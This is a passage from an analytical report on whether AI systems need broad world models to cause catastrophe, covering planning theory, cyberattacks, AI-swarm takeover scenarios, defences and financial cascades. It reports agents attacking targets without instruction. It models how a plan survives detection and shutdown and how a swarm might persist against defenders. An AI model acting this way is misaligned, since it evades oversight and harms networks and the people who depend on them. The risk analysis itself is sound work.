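The original proof assumed that the agent observes everything relevant and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions and extends the theorem to less general agents. However, the limit on the error is looser for agents that choose at random. In a fully observed world, with P at 0.5, δ at 0.2 and sequences of 201 sub-goals, the limit is about 0.087 for these agents instead of about 0.056, and the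 result holds only if δ is below one half.

The proof does not apply to a system that carries out a single plan. The observer in the proof learns about the lever by changing the goal and watching the agent's choice change. A system with one fixed plan makes the same moves whatever goal it is given. It may have copied the plan, received it from a person or found it by luck, so one successful attack would not prove that the attacker had a broad world model. But a fixed plan works only as long as nothing unexpected happens. Once the system has to find another way in, or calm someone who has become suspicious, it needs competence at many goals, and the theorem becomes relevant again. The partial-model theorem covers the systems in between, which have a limited set of aims.

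The theorem also assumes that the probabilities stay the same over time, but people who learn from an attack would change them. Richens and colleagues think the limits on agents are probably stricter in realistic environments. They conclude that where learning an accurate model in advance isn't feasible, an agent has to learn as it goes to succeed at long tasks, and it can learn only as fast as the world responds.

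### Planning again after every observation

*HaM-World* (2026) shows how little foresight a controller may need if it can keep checking the results of its actions. The tasks used a standard set of simulated bodies: a cart that has to swing a pole upright, a running "cheetah", a finger that spins an object and a jointed arm that reaches for a target. At each step, the planner uses its world model to compare many possible sequences of actions. It carries out only the first action of the one it rates highest, observes the result and plans again. After training the planner, the researchers varied only how many steps ahead it looked.

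| Task | Score looking 6 steps ahead | Best score, and the horizon that gave it | Score looking 20 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 58.9 | 63.6 (12 steps) | 61.7 |
| Cheetah | 184.4 | 196.2 (14 steps) | 168.1 |
| Finger | 254.0 | 254.0 (6 steps) | 36.0 |
| Arm | 150.6 | 150.6 (6 steps) | 126.0 |

The best planning horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on every task, although each run lasted several times longer than that. Planning 20 steps ahead took more than three times as much computing time as the default of 6 steps and made three of the four results worse, with a very large drop in the score on the finger task.

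When the researchers gave the planner 64 possible action sequences from the same starting point, it ranked the best one first only a third of the time. An older system, TD-MPC2, forecast more accurately 20 steps ahead on all four tasks, but *HaM-World*'s planner forecast more accurately 3 to 5 steps ahead and scored higher on all four. The comparison of forecasts is rough because each system's errors are measured in its own internal units. Still, the results fit the idea that a planner gains little from accurate forecasts far beyond its next few moves if it keeps checking its situation.

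The model with the best next-step predictions is not necessarily the best planner. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, compared three trained versions of a world model on a simple task in which a point has to reach a goal in an arena of two rooms joined by a door. Their next-step errors were 83, 41 and 12 percent of the error from predicting that nothing moves. When the goal was 25 frames ahead in a recorded run, they reached it in 78, 84 and 94 percent of trials respectively. As expected, the versions with lower error succeeded more often in this test.

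With the goal 100 frames ahead, the versions no longer ranked in the same order. The least accurate version succeeded in 54 percent of trials, and the other two in 12 and 20 percent. Tripling the number of steps allowed raised the least accurate version's success rate to 80 percent and hardly helped the others. The two more accurate versions tended to overshoot, and under the original step limit they finished farther from the goal, on average, than an agent that moved at random.

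This test was small, with three versions and no repeated training runs. The least accurate version also used one past frame while the others used three, which Singh acknowledges could explain the difference. Next-step accuracy was a poor guide to long-range planning here, but the results don't show that accuracy harms it.

Lee and colleagues give an example of how a planner can choose badly even when its model predicts most things well. One program succeeds 80 percent of the time and another 30 percent. Each run also prints ten irrelevant items, which read "yes" 10 percent of the time for the better program and 90 percent for the worse one. If the model has to use a single rate for success and all ten items, the best fit is 0.16 for the better program and 0.85 for the worse one, so the planner picks the worse one every time.

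### What retries are worth

Feedback also lets a system notice that a step has failed and try it again. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, each of which works 90 percent of the time. With one try per step, the whole plan succeeds with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12 percent. With up to three tries, a step fails only if all three fail, which happens one time in a thousand, so the plan succeeds 98 percent of the time even though the system's predictions are no better.

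This assumes that a failure costs nothing. Now let f be the chance that a failed try ends the whole plan, for example because someone notices and shuts the system down. The system reaches a second try only if the first one fails and the plan survives, which has probability 0.1(1 − f). The chance of getting through one step in three tries is then

0.9 × [1 + 0.1(1 − f) + (0.1(1 − f))²]

That comes to 98.8 percent if f is 10 percent and 94.7 percent if f is 50 percent, a difference that becomes large over 20 steps.

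| Chance that a failed try ends the plan | Success with one try per step | With three tries | With unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12% | 98% | 100% |
| 10% | 12% | 79% | 80% |
| 50% | 12% | 34% | 34% |

When a failure can end the plan, allowing more than three tries adds almost nothing to the chance of success. The system can make up for the danger only by failing less often, which usually means predicting better. If each try works 90 percent of the time and a tenth of failures end the plan, the plan succeeds 79 percent of the time. If half of failures end it, each try has to work about 97.7 percent of the time to match that, which means making fewer than a quarter as many mistakes.

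The calculation assumes that tries are independent. This assumption is most likely to fail when the system fails because of a false belief that it still holds on the next try. In the extreme case, the system completely misunderstands 10 percent of the steps and can't get through them however many times it tries. Even if failures are harmless, the plan then succeeds only 12 percent of the time, the same as with one try per step. If half of the failures come from such misunderstandings and half from bad luck, three tries per step give the plan about a 36 percent chance of success, compared with 98 percent if tries were independent.

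The assumption also fails when defenders oppose the plan. Suppose each failure alerts them, so that the first try at a step works 90 percent of the time, the second 60 percent and the third 30 percent. Even if their alertness returns to its original level before each new step, the plan's chance of success falls from 98 to 57 percent. It would fall further if they stayed alert.

Other kinds of dependence help the plan. A system that learns why it failed will do better on its next try. The steps may also share a cause, such as a security team that is competent or careless throughout. If that one factor decided all 20 steps, the plan would succeed 90 percent of the time with a single try at each. An analyst who multiplies the step probabilities as if they were independent can overestimate or underestimate the plan's chance of success.

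### When feedback can replace foresight

For a system to get by on checking instead of predicting, the feedback has to be fast, truthful, cheap and survivable.

Feedback is fast when the result of one action arrives before the system has to choose the next. *HaM-World* tested the finger task with a two-step delay between choosing an action and carrying it out, and the score fell from 254 to 74. Making the object 50 percent heavier, a change that was not in the planner's training, lowered the score only to 211. When results take months to appear, a system that has to act in the meantime must rely on its forecasts.

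Feedback is truthful if it reflects what really happened. When the same researchers blanked out a random 30 percent of the finger's sensor readings at every step, the score fell to 92. Lee and colleagues studied three AI agents that write machine-learning programs and normally run each one to see how well it does. When the researchers replaced those runs with a fast judge that picked the better of two programs only 56 percent of the time, all three agents' final scores fell. The agents treated the judge's guesses as measurements, so a wrong guess went uncorrected until they ran a program. People can also give false feedback on purpose, for example by pretending to go along with something they mean to resist.

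A system that predicts badly needs many more attempts, so it matters how much time and resources each one takes. In an idealised calculation by Lee and colleagues, a judge that is right 61.5 percent of the time needs 907 candidates to do as well as a judge that is right 79.4 percent of the time does with 8. A single run in their field can take hours, so they trained a better judge on 5,000 pairs of programs whose real results they knew. It reached 79.4 percent accuracy, and the agents finished their tasks 4.4 to 7.5 times faster with scores that were about as good or better. Good forecasts replaced slow feedback in this case, but only because somebody had already carried out thousands of real runs.

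A failure is survivable if the system can try again with its access, resources and, where it matters, secrecy intact. Richens and colleagues note that an agent would have to learn a world model if it had to solve their tasks without repeated attempts, perhaps because failure meant death. Rehearsing in a safe copy of the real setting might replace those attempts if the copy is close enough. It may have to be very close, as Singh discovered by accident when he tested his early models in a small mock-up to save computing time. The mock-up had the same two rooms, wall, door and agent as the original, but its border and the size and position of its door were different. A person could hardly tell the two apart, yet in the mock-up the models planned worse than an agent that moved at random.

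A plan that meets all four conditions for nineteen steps still depends on foresight at the twentieth if a mistake there cannot be undone.

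## Cyberattacks that spread through computer networks

An AI can get fast, accurate feedback from a computer with little effort or risk, more easily than from almost anything else it might attack. A server accepts or rejects a password within a second or so, and it rarely gives a false response, as a person might. Failed attempts seldom matter, because any server on the public internet receives automated break-in attempts all day and its owners ignore nearly all of them. An attacker can often get a copy of the target's software and practise on it in private.

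*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the American consultancy Booz Allen, divides an intrusion into seven stages, from scouting the target to controlling its network. Most stages end in a result the attacker can check, such as a working login. An intrusion may take dozens of steps, but the attacker seldom has to predict more than a few steps ahead.

Organisations all over the world run the same software, and a weakness in one copy is present in every other copy that hasn't been fixed. An attacker who understands one product can therefore get into thousands of organisations without knowing what any of them does. If their machines are connected, the attack can spread between them automatically.

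### Two disasters that required no model of society

On 27 June 2017, a destructive program later named NotPetya began to spread from Ukraine. The American and British governments blamed Russian military intelligence. The attackers had broken into the maker of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine use to file taxes, and had sent out NotPetya through its update service. Inside each company, NotPetya copied itself from machine to machine and scrambled the data. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying did not bring the data back.

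NotPetya soon spread from multinationals' offices in Ukraine to their computers on other continents. The shipping company Maersk put its losses at up to $300 million, and a White House estimate of the worldwide damage came to about $10 billion. The malware also hit Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft, which suggests that its makers neither predicted nor controlled where it went. They did know that a great many Ukrainian firms ran the same accounting program, and they didn't need to know anything about container ports to stop ships from loading.

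The computer outage of 19 July 2024 was an accident, not an attack. CrowdStrike, an American company whose security software runs on the computers of many large organisations, sent out a faulty automatic update, and Windows machines that installed it crashed and could not restart normally. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it disabled 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, had direct losses of $5.4 billion, excluding Microsoft's.

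The faulty CrowdStrike file had no world model and did not copy itself. The company's update service delivered it to customers, many of whom ran services that the public depends on. Both disasters spread widely because organisations were connected to one another.

### What AI systems have done on real networks

The skilled people who made NotPetya had to find their own way into a supplier, and AI systems have begun to do that kind of work. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decision points. The hackers got into only a few of the targets. Claude's output included fabrications, such as passwords that did not work, but an attacker can discover that kind of mistake by trying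 to log in. The human operators chose the targets, so they supplied most of the broader knowledge about which organisations were worth spying on.

The same month, Google's threat researchers described malicious programs that query a language model while they run, at least one of which was still experimental. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports that by September 2026 researchers at both companies were describing hackers who used groups of AI agents to automate attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers ranged from suspected state groups to ordinary criminals, and none of them used Anthropic's strongest models for hacking. Anthropic worries less about AI writing new attack code than about AI helping throughout an intrusion, because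 that help lets attackers work faster and against more targets with fewer resources.

One campaign shows that an attacker now needs to know little about each victim. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes a hacker who used AI agents to attack more than 1,200 websites, starting on 25 September. Over the next few weeks, the agents broke into about 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere, without further work from the hacker. The AI cost about $5,000, or about $4 for each site tried and $50 for each company breached.

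The hacker did not need to get into any particular company. A plan that did would have little chance of working, since these agents failed at more than nine in ten sites. With a success rate of one in twelve, an attacker who tries 50 unrelated sites has about a 99 percent chance of getting into at least one. Switching targets also makes it less likely that a single false belief will cause every attempt to fail.

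AI-assisted attacks have mostly relied on old weaknesses. Martin (2026) reports, in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, has seen a marked rise in such attacks since September. But the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses exploited were new, and that the AI agents' tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. Three weeks earlier, Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, officials had said that software makers were fixing flaws at a much higher rate but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The two statements are compatible if attackers are using AI to take more advantage of familiar mistakes, such as exposed passwords, and have yet to make much use of the newly discovered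 flaws.

### Tests on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges and measures whether a model can take control of them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an attack on a small, weakly defended network. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the first version of the model finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version finished it in 6. The later version was also the first model to complete an attack on a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

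AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a much better defended network with no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into it the first time AISI tested them. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

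The models started with only a goal and had no accurate model of the network. They formed hypotheses about it, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. They acquired an accurate model by acting on the network, much as Richens and colleagues expect agents to do when learning in advance isn't feasible.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several ways in which the network was easier to attack than a real one. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' own protections. A mistake in the network's setup let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The simulated company had no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on. Above all, it had automated protection on its machines but no security team,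 so nobody investigated the attacks. The median run lasted about 15 hours, during which a real security team could have noticed it. In terms of the demand profile, the models faced almost no adaptive opposition, and a failed attempt could hardly ever end the plan.

But some real organisations wouldn't notice an attack either. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes authorised test attacks by the American cybersecurity agency CISA on two organisations that run critical infrastructure. The testers gained wide control of both networks, and only one organisation's security team detected and contained the initial break-in.

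Results on real products are more mixed than those on Zero Energy. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security skills, reports that the model solved 63 percent of easy challenges on real software and hardware, 30 percent of medium ones, 39 percent of hard ones, and none in the top category, "elite". An attacker may therefore still fail to get into one extremely well-protected system, but will probably succeed somewhere if there are many systems to choose from.

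OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. Neither condition requires the model to predict how a government or a market will react. OpenAI rates both Astra models Critical, and AISI said its results support that rating.

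### Weaknesses in shared cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography keeps messages secret and proves who sent them by relying on mathematical problems that nobody should be able to solve in a reasonable time. The companies said the weaknesses lie in the mathematics and have always existed. They also said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods.

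Breaking cryptography requires an even narrower model of the world than breaking into a network does. A mathematician or an AI system can look for a weakness without contacting any target. They can often check a proposed attack by running it on practice data, where no defender sees the failures. Yet banks, hospitals and governments may all use the same algorithm, so a single mathematical result can affect all of them at once.

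A fix may also take longer to spread than the weakness. Software makers can often correct a programming mistake within days, but replacing a cryptographic method means changing every system that uses it and every system that communicates with those. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish their own replacement in several years and now aim for the first half of 2027. The companies have withheld details that determine how serious the discovery is, including how much computing an attack would take.

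### Narrow access, physical damage

Attackers can do physical damage in the same way if the computers they reach control machines. On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers remotely took over refrigeration controls made by the Danish company Danfoss in supermarkets across France. *Cyberattacks hit European grocers* (Zorz, 2026) reports that staff arrived the next morning to find refrigerators and freezers heating instead of cooling, and the food inside spoiled. *French supermarket chains say cyberattack forced refrigerator shutdown* (AFP, 2026) reports that the attack hit 150 to 200 Intermarché shops and almost 100 Coopérative U shops. Paris prosecutors said that it also started fires. Some shops lost goods worth hundreds of thousands of euros.

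The early reports did not establish that AI played any role. Security researchers had published flaws in one range of Danfoss controllers in August, but nobody had confirmed that the attackers used them. The attack still shows how narrow access can have wide effects, because hundreds of shops used the same supplier. The attackers had to predict how one kind of controller would respond to a command, but they did not need to know what was in the freezers.

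The damage was also limited in ways the attackers did not choose. Some managers received alerts in time, and some shops saved part of their stock because the attack reached them shortly before opening. The attack did not spread from one freezer to another, so it harmed only the shops whose controls the attackers had reached.

### Could a swarm take over the internet?

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that frontier models could disrupt finance, critical infrastructure and national security. In September, he warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked machines under common control) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

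Amodei's argument starts from the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. The attacks did little damage, which he attributes to the agents' limited abilities. He thinks a more capable swarm with the same disregard for its instructions could have caused a catastrophe. He adds that AI has been improving much faster since the summer because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. His warning covers March to September 2027, so it has not yet been tested.

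Several security experts told Sabin that they doubted it. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify called a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible and very expensive, because the internet consists of many different networks and technologies, and asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, pointed to the cost of computing. An ordinary botnet runs almost free on the machines it has hijacked, but a swarm needs AI models and powerful computers to run them. If the swarm uses a commercial model, its provider can watch for attacks and cut it off, while an open model, which anyone can download, still requires somebody to pay for the computing. Greg Notch of the security company Expel complained that people can invent endless science-fiction plots if they don't have to show how the events would come about.

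Other experts' views were closer to Amodei's. Rahul Madduluri of the company Doppel said persistent swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage, since they would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti said a swarm does not have to be perfect, because thousands of agents making good enough decisions at high speed could cause serious disruption.

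The two groups are partly talking about different endpoints, and a simple model shows how much the difference matters. Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM applied the mathematics of epidemics to computer viruses in 1991. In a version of that approach, v is the share of all machines that the swarm knows how to hijack. Each hijacked machine makes β attempts a day on machines chosen at random, and defenders clean up a share c of the hijacked machines each day. If i is the share currently hijacked, the botnet stops growing when new infections equal clean-ups:

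β · i · (v − i) = c · i, which gives i = v − c/β

Suppose that a botnet can hijack 30 percent of machines and that each hijacked machine makes two hijacking attempts a day. If defenders clean up 20 percent of hijacked machines a day, the botnet levels off at 20 percent of all machines. If they clean up 50 percent a day, it levels off at 5 percent, and if they clean up more than 60 percent, it dies out.

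The botnet can never hold more than the share v, however fast it spreads. One weakness in a very common product might make v large enough for an enormous outage. Getting v close to 100 percent is much harder, because the swarm would also have to handle phones, home routers, factory controllers, bank mainframes and military networks disconnected from the public internet. Each additional product takes more work to learn and adds fewer machines than the last. Dhamani's objection about varied networks amounts to a claim that the swarm must understand more kinds of systems to take over more machines.

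To be "persistent", an attack would need a still broader model of the world. When defenders clean a machine, they usually also fix the weakness, so v shrinks over time. A traditional worm can't find new weaknesses to replace the old ones, but a swarm of capable agents could, which is probably the best argument for taking Amodei's warning seriously. The swarm would then be competing with software companies that also use AI to find weaknesses. It would also face network operators who can disconnect customers, cloud companies that can shut down servers, and governments that can order them to. To keep control for months, the swarm would have to anticipate these people's decisions, which requires a model of institutions as well as computers.

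Lee's point about computing also applies to the swarm, because most hijacked machines are too weak to run a strong AI model. The swarm could try to hijack data centres full of AI chips, but their owners watch expensive hardware closely and can turn it off.

Amodei's figure of $200 billion in damage is easier to defend than the takeover. NotPetya started from one accounting program and did about $10 billion of damage, so $200 billion would take the equivalent of twenty such attacks. That would be hard, but it would not require controlling the whole internet, or controlling anything for long.

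### Defences that remove feedback, retries or propagation

If an attacker relies on trial and error, defenders can gain a lot by making that harder, even if they can't remove every weakness. Some defences make the feedback less informative or misleading. A login page can give the same reply to a wrong username as to a wrong password, so that a failed attempt reveals less about which usernames exist. Defenders can also set up decoy machines that look valuable but contain nothing of use. An agent that finds one may spend hours learning about a network that doesn't exist, and its activity there alerts the defenders.

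Other defences limit retries. A security team that finds an intruder and removes every foothold forces the attacker to start again, often with less chance of success. AI companies can also limit retries by closing accounts. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into forbidden hacking help, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a real attacker's attempts were independent and each had an 8.5 percent chance of working, ten attempts would have about a 59 percent chance of at least one success. Refusals protect far better if the company notices the failed attempts and blocks further ones. But companies can't block attempts this way when attackers use open models, which the NCSC names as one reason why AI-assisted attacks have become cheap.

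Propagation is the most valuable of the three to stop because it turns a break-in into a disaster. Companies can divide their networks so that a hijacked machine in the accounts office can't reach the one that runs a port. Suppliers can send an update to a small group of customers first and check whether anything breaks, which would have confined CrowdStrike's mistake to a small fraction of the machines it disabled. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Both measures reduce v in the model above.

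AI has also helped defenders find flaws. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month. Martin also reports that the NCSC's Dave Chismon still expects AI to help attackers more for now. Chismon quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that all offensive problems are technical problems. An attacker loses very little if an AI agent crashes a stranger's server. Defenders have to test changes and get other people's agreement, which takes time, because an agent that crashes their own company's server causes the outage it was supposed to prevent. Installing fixes everywhere within hours also brings back some of the danger of the CrowdStrike outage, since a bad fix would spread just as fast.

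### How far the harm is recoverable

Most damage to computers is recoverable because people can reinstall software. After NotPetya, Maersk rebuilt about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days, while its staff worked with paper and private phones. It was also lucky that a power cut had taken one server in Ghana offline before the attack, because that server held the only surviving copy of the records of who was allowed to do what on the company's network. After the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, technicians had to repair many machines by hand, and about 97 percent of the affected systems were running again within a week.

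Some losses are permanent even if the computers are restored. Stolen secrets can't be made secret again, and patients may die while a hospital's systems are down. Damaged equipment can take much longer to replace than software, and a large electrical transformer may take more than a year. Recovery also depends on outside suppliers. Maersk could buy new computers because the firms that made them were still working, but they might not be if an attack disabled power, communications and payments in many countries at once.

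A cyberattack could plausibly cause a severe catastrophe, but it is unlikely to cause extinction or irreversible collapse by itself. For either to happen, the outage would have to last until societies could no longer repair it, even with millions of people who have physical access to the machines trying to do so. An attack could also start something that computers alone can't contain, such as a panic among the depositors of an attacked bank.

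The table rates two outcomes. Both begin with the same kind of break-in. The second demands more, almost entirely because the attacker must break into every kind of system and keep control of them while people try to stop the attack.

| | Severe outage through shared software | Lasting control of most of the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | One common product and the way into it | Most kinds of computer and network, plus the companies and governments that would respond |
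| Accuracy | High for the product, close to none for the organisations that use it | High for many products, rough for the responses |
| Horizon | Short, a few steps at a time | Short for each break-in, weeks or months for keeping control |
| Feedback | Fast and mostly truthful | Fast from machines, slow and sometimes deceptive from defenders |
| Retries | Cheap and plentiful until someone notices | Cheap at first, fewer as defenders fix weaknesses and cut off computing |
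| Opposition | Often weak before the outage, strong during the repair | Strong, worldwide and adaptive |
| Who supplies the knowledge | The AI, a human attacker, or nobody if the cause is an accident | Mostly the AI, since few people understand so many systems |

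## Financial crises driven by automated decisions

Financial harm can spread from firm to firm without anyone breaking into a computer, because firms react to the same prices. A trading system can operate with only the prices of the things it trades and a record of what it owns and owes. Prices arrive many times a second, and orders are confirmed almost immediately. A failed harvest or a lost election affects the system only through prices. In the terms of influence-based abstraction, prices are the influence sources, and the system's model can omit nearly everything that determines them.

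Trading changes prices, but a small trader can ignore its own effect on them. When thousands of systems follow similar rules, they tend to sell at the same moments, and each treats the price fall as outside news even though their combined selling partly caused it.

### How forced selling feeds on itself

Suppose a fund owns shares worth $100 million and bought $80 million of them with borrowed money, so its own stake is $20 million. Its lender requires that the shares never be worth more than five times the stake. If the price falls by 2 percent, the shares are worth $98 million, but the fund still owes $80 million, so its stake shrinks to $18 million. The fund can now hold at most $90 million of shares, so it has to sell $8 million of them, about 8 percent of its holdings, to repay part of the loan.

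Now suppose that many funds have the same rule, and that the price falls by 0.1 percent whenever they all sell 1 percent of their shares. Selling 8 percent lowers the price by another 0.8 percent. That forces them to sell a further 3.2 percent, which lowers the price by 0.32 percent, and so on. The rounds get smaller and add up to a fall of about 3.3 percent. In general,

total fall = first fall / (1 − (L − 1) · m)

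L is the permitted ratio of shares to stake, here 5, and m is the percentage fall in price when the funds sell 1 percent of their holdings, here 0.1.

If twice as many funds follow the rule, m doubles to 0.2 and the same 2 percent shock ends in a fall of about 10 percent. With two and a half times the original number, the denominator reaches zero. Each round of selling is then as large as the last, and the selling continues until outside buyers find the price attractive or someone halts trading.

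No fund in this example forecasts anything or knows that the others exist. Better foresight wouldn't necessarily help, since a fund that predicted the others' sales would do best to sell first.

People have argued for decades about how much this mechanism contributes to real crashes. On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell by 22.6 percent. Many investors were using "portfolio insurance", a rule that sold index futures (contracts whose value follows a share index) as the market fell, and one theory is that their sales set off a cascade. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American futures markets, argued that this theory explained at most a limited, short-term shift in prices, and that the shift resulted from a broader change in what investors thought shares were worth (CFTC, 1988). A presidential task force attributed more of the crash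 to mechanical selling. The disagreement matters because a price that falls only through forced selling should recover once the selling stops, as it did in 2010.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The official account of that day is the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, written jointly with staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, in an already nervous market, a mutual fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The company wanted to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The program aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

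Trading volume gave the program misleading feedback. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought much of what was sold early on and soon began trading contracts among themselves. Volume rose although few new buyers had arrived, and the program responded by selling faster. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts. The E-mini's price fell by more than 5 percent in the four and a half minutes before its low point. At 2:45:28, buyers' outstanding orders totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the level early that day.

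At that moment, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose, and by 3:08 it was nearly back to where it had started. But between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 individual shares and funds took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examines the trading records of more than 15,000 E-mini accounts on the day of the crash and the three days before. It classes 16 accounts as high-frequency traders because they traded far more often than any others and never held large positions for long. The 16 accounted for about 34 percent of trading on the earlier days and 29 percent on the day of the crash. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they couldn't have absorbed an order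 for 75,000.

During the crash, high-frequency traders' buying had the same second-by-second relationship to the price as on the days before. They kept their holdings small, as usual, partly by selling about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, when prices were already dropping. Kirilenko and colleagues do not infer cause from this pattern, since prices and holdings affect each other. But it does suggest that a crash can happen without any of the main trading systems malfunctioning. The systems were running the same rules that had worked the day before, but one seller wanted to sell far more than the usual buyers could take.

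The cause of the crash remains disputed. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reports that the seller, Waddell & Reed, denied that its trades had disrupted the market. In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, a practice known as spoofing. They alleged that these orders had contributed to the crash. Sarao later pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing. If the orders did contribute, this cause also depended on local knowledge of how other traders' programs respond to a long queue of sellers.

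### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012 because one of its programs received no signal that customers' orders had been filled and kept sending more orders to market. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a function called Power Peg, which split each customer's order into smaller ones. A counter was meant to stop the function once the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter elsewhere in the code and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

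In late July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the signal once used to switch on Power Peg. A technician failed to install the code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". The emails weren't designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were filled, but that information never reached the program placing the orders. In one attempt to fix the problem while the system was still running, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg on them too.

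In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades covering 397 million shares. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. In 37 of these stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight's trades made up over half of the trading. Knight's parent company merged with a rival in July 2013, and the SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million that October.

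Other firms' systems kept Knight Capital's losses from growing into a wider crisis because they did not make the same mistake and traded against Knight's faulty orders, often at a profit. If a shared supplier had sent the faulty program to fifty brokers, much as CrowdStrike sent its faulty update to many customers, far fewer firms would have been left to trade against the errors.

### Learning to act together without a model of competition

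Forced sellers act alike because they follow the same rule, and Knight's servers acted alike because they ran the same code. Learning systems can come to act alike even without a shared rule. The best evidence comes from pricing experiments, where the result is high prices rather than a crash.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two competing firms whose prices were set by Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each algorithm could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices charged in the previous round. It kept a table of 3,375 numbers, one for each of its own prices in each of the 225 situations it could remember. Each number estimated the long-run profit from choosing that price in that situation. After every round, the algorithm changed a single number:

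new estimate = (1 − α) · old estimate + α · (profit now + δ · best estimate for the next situation)

Here α is the learning rate and δ is the weight given to the future. If α is 0.15, δ is 0.95, the old estimate is 5, the profit is 0.3 and the best next estimate is 6, the new estimate is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.95 × 6), or 5.15. The calculation does not represent demand, costs or the existence of a rival. The algorithms began by choosing prices at random and experimented less and less over time.

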